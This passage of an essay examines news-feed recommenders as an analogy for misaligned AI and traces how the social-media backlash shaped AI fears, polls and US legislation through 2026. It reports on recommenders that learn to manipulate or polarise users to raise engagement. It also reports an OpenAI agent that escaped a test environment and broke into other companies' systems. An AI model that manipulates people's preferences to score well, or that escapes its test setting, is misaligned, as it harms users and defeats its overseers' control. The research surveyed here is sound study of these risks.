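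She has also become easier to predict. A guess that she will click on the next political video is now right 80% of the time, while no method of guessing her clicks on gardening videos can be expected to be right more than 50% of the time. But predictability by itself has no value to the site, since a user who never clicked on anything would be perfectly predictable and earn it nothing.

Engineers often set how far-sighted a system is with a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1. A click *t* videos from now counts *γᵗ* times as much as a click now, so at *γ* = 0 only the next click matters. If the site can go on showing videos forever, politics is the better choice when

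−0.2 − 0.1*γ* + 0.1*γ*³ + 0.2*γ*⁴ + 0.3*γ*⁵/(1 − *γ*) > 0,

where each number is the political click rate minus the gardening rate. This is true when *γ* is above about 0.71.

The result depends on several assumptions. Her interest in politics has to grow with exposure until it exceeds her interest in gardening. If her political click rate stopped rising at 50%, or she got bored, later clicks would never make up for the early losses. She also has to stay on the site. If each political video carried a 5% chance that she would leave for good, the expected total over 20 videos would fall from 14.5 to 8.9, and even the far-sighted recommender would choose gardening. Finally, the system needs a way to discover the pattern, such as data from other users who have already watched a lot of politics.

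Real users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts earlier models, in which users absorb whatever they see, with one in which they react to recommendations. Under some conditions in its model, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on a reactive user's opinion.

The starting rates matter too. If she had clicked on 60% of political videos at the start, the short-sighted recommender would also have shown her only political videos, and her tastes would have drifted just as far. A commenter on *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raised this problem with Russell's claim, arguing that extreme political content gets clicks in the short term anyway, so training would probably favour it even if it changed no one's views. A feed full of angry politics is therefore not evidence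 that the software has learned to change people.

### From an argument to a research subject

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the idea more precise in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They considered a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as cheating, although the scoring rule allows it.

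Krueger and colleagues also distinguished between whether an incentive exists and whether a program can learn it. If training counts only the next click, changing users may still bring more clicks later, but the program gets no feedback about that effect, so the incentive stays hidden from it. The researchers worried that engineers could reveal it by accident.

To test this, they had programs play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered a program's current score by half a point and raised its next score by one point. Always cooperating averaged 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A program trained only on its current score should still defect, and with ordinary training the programs did.

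Then the researchers added population-based training, in which a computer trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one's own training still ignored the future. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the computer chose which to copy.

The same method had a similar effect on a simulated news site. It made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This happened only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation shows that a different training method can increase the change in readers' interests without anyone altering the goal. It can't show that real articles change readers' interests, because Krueger and colleagues built that effect into the simulation. Their remedy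 was to keep moving programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier moves. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

A company's engineers could make the same mistake themselves. If they run several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the most engagement, they may choose a version that changes its users, even if the software in every version optimizes only for the next click.

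*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders that plan ahead by design, because they are trained by trial and error to maximise their rewards over time. In the paper's simulation, a standard reinforcement learning program consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones would get clicks more reliably.

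Preventing this is difficult, partly because the software records clicks, not opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. To keep the software from changing people's opinions, an engineer would first need a way to tell what those opinions were.

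### Which changes are bad?

The gardener might be glad that she discovered politics. Judged by her clicks, she is more satisfied than ever, so we need some other standard to say that she was manipulated.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed two such standards in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, users' tastes could drift, and users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore more profitable. The researchers valued the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content. The tastes developed under random content were a rough stand-in for how users would have changed without a recommender.

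| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one but did more harm, as the more capable machine did in the flooded valley example. Its users ended up choosing things that had slightly negative value by their original preferences.

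The penalty added the other two measures to the recommender's goal. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree. The recommender's high scores on the other two measures are also less impressive because the researchers had trained it to achieve them.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged the other limits. They designed the simulation so that the system would do better by changing users, and they wrote that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Their standards would also flag harmless changes, such as a hobby that someone found through a feed but would never have found in random content. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach, with a budget for the total shift a system may cause in a person's preferences and a cap on the shift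 in any one step. Someone would still have to decide how large the budget should be and what baseline to measure the changes against.

Changing tastes are also a problem for Russell's own solution to the control problem. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from how people behave, which would give the machines a reason to accept correction. But Russell (2022) conceded in *If We Succeed* that such a machine might gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. Work on news feeds could therefore help with more advanced AI, even if no feed ever becomes dangerous in the way a superintelligence might.

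Other researchers started with the feeds. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) treated recommender design as a case of value alignment and collected examples of companies that had changed their systems to promote well-being, diversity or accuracy. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* made the case for this work to effective altruists, many of whom worried about AI existential risk. It suggested, for example, letting users choose to have a recommender filter out text likely to make them angry. In 2022, AI alignment researchers wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* with journalists, lawyers, psychologists and political scientists.

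### Do real feeds plan ahead?

Russell's description of the goal was out of date for at least one large platform. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube replaced click-through with watch time and the length of a visit as its main targets around 2011 or 2012. This doesn't weaken his argument much, since a site can also increase watch time by changing its users, and Russell later wrote of "clickthrough or a related metric".

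A more serious problem for Russell is that his mechanism requires a far-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally been short-sighted, although companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement, with YouTube and Meta among the leaders. Kasirzadeh and Evans also name Facebook as a platform that had begun to use reinforcement learning. The conditions for Russell's mechanism have therefore probably become more common since he described it. But he was blaming the feeds of 2016 for political events, and the simpler explanation for those feeds is that divisive posts got clicks straight away.

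Feedback between users and software occurs on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign meant to do social good changed what users engaged with. People started this change, but it outlasted the campaign because the recommender learned from the users' new behaviour.

### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

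Russell is right only if feeds also affect people's politics. In the first large experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, showed others fewer reshared posts, and showed another group fewer posts from like-minded sources. In 2023 they reported no detectable effect on polarisation. Audits of YouTube had also found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software mostly shows people views like their own.

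Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the Meta results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. An algorithm could change people in ways that last after it is turned off, and an experiment that only turns it off would miss this. To test this, they assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some had to switch the algorithm on and others off, and 4,965 people completed the study.

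Switching off X's algorithmic feed had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users tend to keep following such accounts after they switch it off.

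This supports part of Russell's argument, since a feed changed people's opinions and the change seems likely to last. It doesn't support the part about extremism, because switching the algorithm on or off didn't make people more partisan or more hostile to the other party. The researchers also didn't show that X's software promoted conservative posts because those posts would bring in more clicks later. They note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. Only 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose that feed may respond to the algorithm differently from those who never leave the algorithmic feed.

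Other researchers have reordered feeds themselves, using software that participants install in their web browsers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 election. For a week, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in some participants' feeds and added more of these posts to others'. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder.

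Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is awkward for Russell, because it suggests that a feed that maximised engagement would favour political posts without particularly favouring extremists. The analysis was exploratory and covered only one platform, and other studies have found that hostility does attract engagement.

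*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, and its lead researcher works at Russell's centre. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources.

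On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold even if the alternatives had no effect. Still, measured polarisation was lower with all five alternatives, and the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so it is probably real and small.

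More surprisingly, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, though they spent 0.37 less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. If X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, outsiders should not have been able to increase it while making the feed friendlier. At least on that measure, X's software was not the highly effective optimiser that Russell's argument suggests.

None of these effects comes close to the resurgence of fascism. Hostility between American parties has also been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rise began well before Facebook existed. The experiments could still understate the effects of feeds. Stray and colleagues changed what people saw on computers but not on phones. They also could not change what politicians and journalists write to attract attention, which affects the control group too. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization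 in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. This is closer to the result Russell predicted, though it occurred in a setting the researchers had designed.

### How good is the analogy?

Feeds are a good example of a misspecified objective, even if they never change anyone's mind. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that asked 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People often reply to things that make them angry, and the software counts a reply as a sign of interest. A system can fail this way without any planning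 if the measure it optimizes differs from what people want.

People can also see the difference when a feed is ranked for another goal. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments in which users chose how much weight to give various values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. The harm from optimising engagement may depend on the type of content, though. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised a model in which people make impulsive choices that they later regret. In that model, some kinds of content work like junk food and others don't, so maximising engagement might do more harm with celebrity news than with science videos.

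The analogy fails where superintelligence is supposed to become uncontrollable. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine would protect its goal by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. A feed chooses posts and can't stop an engineer from replacing it. YouTube's engineers changed their system's goal when the company wanted something different, and X users could turn the algorithm off by choosing another tab. A harmful feed usually stays in use because the company profits from it, which is closer to Stross's comparison of corporations to AI than to a machine that resists correction.

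Gauthier and colleagues' results complicate the idea that people can simply switch off a bad system. Users could switch off the algorithm, but its effects on whom they followed would probably remain. A system can leave damage that is hard to undo even if it does nothing to prevent people from switching it off. Still, following the wrong accounts is far less serious than human extinction, and users can unfollow them.

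How much the analogy should change a sceptic's mind depends on why they doubted the warnings. In 2015 a sceptic could reasonably have said that competent engineers would not give a powerful system a badly chosen goal and release it to billions of people. Social media feeds are good evidence against that. But they provide almost no evidence against another objection, held by many AI researchers, that machines were nowhere near capable enough to escape human control.

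## How did the fight over social media shape the return of AI fears after 2022?

Fear of AI returned to the front pages after ChatGPT appeared, and critics of social media supplied many of the arguments. Even if the techlash had earlier taken attention from AI, it contributed to the later alarm by leaving behind experienced campaigners, lawyers who knew how to sue technology companies, and senators who regretted how they had handled Facebook. It contributed much less to the fear that a machine might escape human control, which grew mainly because of what AI could do.

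### From attention to AI

The clearest link between the alarm over social media and the later alarm over AI is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. In 2017 he warned on American television that smartphones worked like slot machines. Early in 2018 he and other former technology workers launched the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that grew out of a campaign called Time Well Spent. They accused companies of exploiting people's psychological weaknesses to compete for their attention. Zuckerberg had borrowed the campaign's slogan that January when he announced changes to Facebook's news feed.

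Harris soon compared this danger with superintelligence. In *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary released in September 2020, he says that people are watching for the day when technology surpasses human strengths, and have missed the earlier point when it overpowered human weaknesses. The film portrays a feed's software as three men at a control panel, scheming to keep a teenager on his phone. It may have led some viewers to think of Facebook as using AI for the first time, but they didn't necessarily become more afraid of AI in general.

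In March 2023 Harris and Aza Raskin, another of the center's founders, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because software had chosen what billions of people saw, and said humanity had lost. The second contact, they said, was with software that could write, talk and draw. They expected companies that had competed for attention to compete next for intimacy, through chatbots people would confide in.

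"Lost" is a strong word for the effects researchers have measured. In the field experiments on feeds, reordering posts changed people's warmth towards the other party by one or two degrees out of 100. Harris and Raskin also opened with a weak statistic, from a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Fewer than a fifth of the researchers contacted had replied, and only some of those had answered that question.

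Harris and Raskin then told the audience that their talk was about a race between companies, not a machine that improves itself until nobody can stop it, although they considered that a legitimate worry. They argued that a new technology gives power to whoever has it, so companies hurry to release it, and the race ends badly if nobody coordinates them. Musk had made much the same argument to the governors in 2017, but Harris and Raskin could point to the race between social media companies, which their audience had already lived through.

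### "Congress failed to meet the moment"

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words when Blumenthal asked it how he would open the hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The text complained about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and biased algorithms. Blumenthal had spent years on those subjects, and the text would have suited a hearing on Facebook.

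At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. He said lawmakers should not repeat the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that a week earlier it had unanimously passed four bills on the abuse of children online, after almost two decades of waiting for action on the problem. Even an industry witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, said that AI could not be "another era of move fast and break things", a reference to Facebook's old motto.

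In 2018, members of Congress had mostly discussed Facebook and advanced AI in separate hearings, but now they treated Facebook as the main precedent for AI. Courthouse News reported that some members saw AI as a chance to learn from their failure to regulate social media. Blumenthal repeated the argument in July, at a hearing where Stuart Russell testified. He said that the mistake on social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a release from his office).

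This is a good argument for acting early. By the time of Zuckerberg's hearings in 2018, Facebook had about two billion users and was much harder to change than it would have been ten years before. But the argument doesn't establish which danger to act on. In May, Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment, fraud and deepfakes as potential harms of AI, and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare".

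The comparison with social media could also make an unfamiliar danger sound familiar. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that he had never said what was. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

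### Children, platforms and chatbots

The techlash affected AI most directly through the issue of child safety. In October 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked and had misled the public about the risks. A year later Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm set up to sue platforms. The Center for Humane Technology gave technical advice. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide.

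The lawsuits against chatbot companies borrow a legal strategy from the lawsuits against social media platforms. Section 230 makes it difficult to sue a platform over what a user wrote, so lawyers argued that the product's design was defective. A chatbot company is in a weaker position than Facebook was, since its own software produces the words. None of these cases depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. But they allege that a company built a product to hold a child's attention without enough regard for its other effects on the child, which is close to Russell's complaint about misspecified objectives.

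Lawmakers also connected AI to social media. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2023, that would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, Blumenthal's office quotes him as saying that social media had taught lawmakers not to rely on companies to regulate themselves and that "I'm done with 'trust us'". In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of which covered chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. Members still disagreed over broader measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal had promoted at Altman's hearing two and a half years earlier.

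### The frontier AI bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed laws aimed at the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

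| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

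The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. That addresses Blumenthal's complaint about Section 230, but it also covers a danger absent from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The government could also require companies to keep a set level of human oversight over their AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could, in effect, ban research that AI carries out with no people involved. Nothing in the techlash suggested such a rule, which responds to the possibility Good described in 1965 that machines will improve their own design.

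Events in 2026 explain these bills better than memories of Facebook do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI security the same day. Warner must have started drafting the bill earlier, but the incident gave Congress a real example of an AI escaping, which Musk had lacked in 2017.

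So far Congress has repeated its record on social media more than it has learned from that record. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that week for a vote on their own AI bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

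### Do present and existential worries now rise together?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is well above the 55% Monmouth found in 2023, but the questions differ, and it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen than to be worried about it.

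Americans' general views of AI were also more negative than positive in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The share with positive views depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. The comparison left out polls of volunteers from online panels because such polls can be badly biased.

Both worries could be high without one contributing to the other, so it helps to see whether they change at the same time. YouGov (2025) asked about several worries in March and June 2025.

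| Worry about AI | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% |
| Misleading deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% |
| Dependence on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% |
| Less human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% |
| Less face-to-face contact (very concerned) | 41% | 46% |

Fear of extinction rose along with complaints that people had long made about social media. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, some of these figures should have fallen. Each change is small enough that chance could explain much of it, and because the same people answered all the questions, an unusually pessimistic sample in June would have raised all of these figures. But such a sample should also have been more worried about work, and the share of workers concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI was 35%, almost exactly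 what it had been since 2023.

Over longer periods, the two kinds of worry have not moved together. YouGov's figure for fear of extinction fell from 46% in 2023 to 37% two years later, then rose again. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then hardly changed, and was 52% in 2026. YouGov uses volunteers and Pew does not, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the jump in Pew's figures came just after ChatGPT's release and years after the worst of the Facebook scandals.

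Concern about AI has become more politically divided since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. There was a similar divide over AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Worries about extinction and about other AI risks seem to rise together in the same people. One likely reason for the partisan gap is that Trump was president again and his officials had spent months dismissing warnings about AI. During the techlash, however, both parties turned against the technology companies at a similar rate.

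People still worry more about present harms than about extinction. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Zhang and Dafoe found roughly the same order in 2018. Fear of extinction has become common even though people rank it below these harms.

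Voters who expect a catastrophe don't necessarily make it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, barely more than the figure of about 5% among everyone else. Politicians who judge the public mood by voters' priorities could therefore easily miss how many voters are afraid of AI.

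### Did the techlash teach journalists to panic?

A less flattering account is that reporters who had learned to treat every technology story as a scandal did the same with AI. Weiss-Blatt, whose research documented the techlash, is now a sharp critic of AI coverage and writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she says the alarm over AI has been "so much more extreme" than the alarm over social media.

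Her evidence that fear attracts readers is good. A *Guardian* journalist said that his article on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The other 87% were not necessarily about extinction, though, and would have included a headline about students cheating with ChatGPT.

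The case that the techlash caused this coverage is weaker, and Weiss-Blatt does not make it in the article. She attributes the coverage to a preference for bad news that existed long before 2017. Reporters had already exaggerated the mild open letter of January 2015, before Facebook's scandals, when most technology journalism was still friendly. The techlash may have made editors more willing to print such stories, and the pack mentality she had described would have spread them faster.

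The journalists she interviewed thought the subject itself made the difference. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said people could potentially do far more with AI than with Facebook. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* called social media "scary, but still just people being people", whereas AI might act for itself. Journalists have an obvious reason to blame the technology rather than their own habits, but those habits do not easily explain why the fear fell and then came back. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before worsening again in 2026, and reporters' interest in bad news did not fall and recover in that time.

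Weiss-Blatt mainly objects that reporters quote warnings of extinction without saying who pays for them. She points to donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with the rationalists, an overlapping community influenced by Yudkowsky. Readers should know who funds any campaign, including this one, though the funding doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. One of the three donors she names is Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so money from the company at the centre of the techlash indirectly helped pay for the return of the warnings about AI.

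### When the companies issued the warnings themselves

Many of the warnings about AI in 2023 came from the heads of the companies building it, whereas the most famous warnings in 2015 came from people who did not sell it. By 2023 the public had also spent years hearing technology executives apologise and promise to do better. A sceptic could reasonably suspect the warnings were marketing, since saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Altman's suggestion that the government license powerful models could also have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate AI themselves.

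The distrust has lasted, but it has not led most people to dismiss the danger. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both views. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll in which most people believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

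People may have believed the warnings for reasons unrelated to the executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, and the escape of OpenAI's agent was more persuasive than any speech. The companies' reputation could still have reduced support for their warnings. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to give people the same warning from a chief executive and from an independent scientist and compare their responses.

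Distrust may even have made people more afraid. The share of Americans who said that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. At least 40% of Americans were therefore concerned about human survival but did not consider autonomous machines the greater danger. Many of them may be asking who controls the technology, as the techlash taught them to do.

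Their distrust also affects what they want done. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
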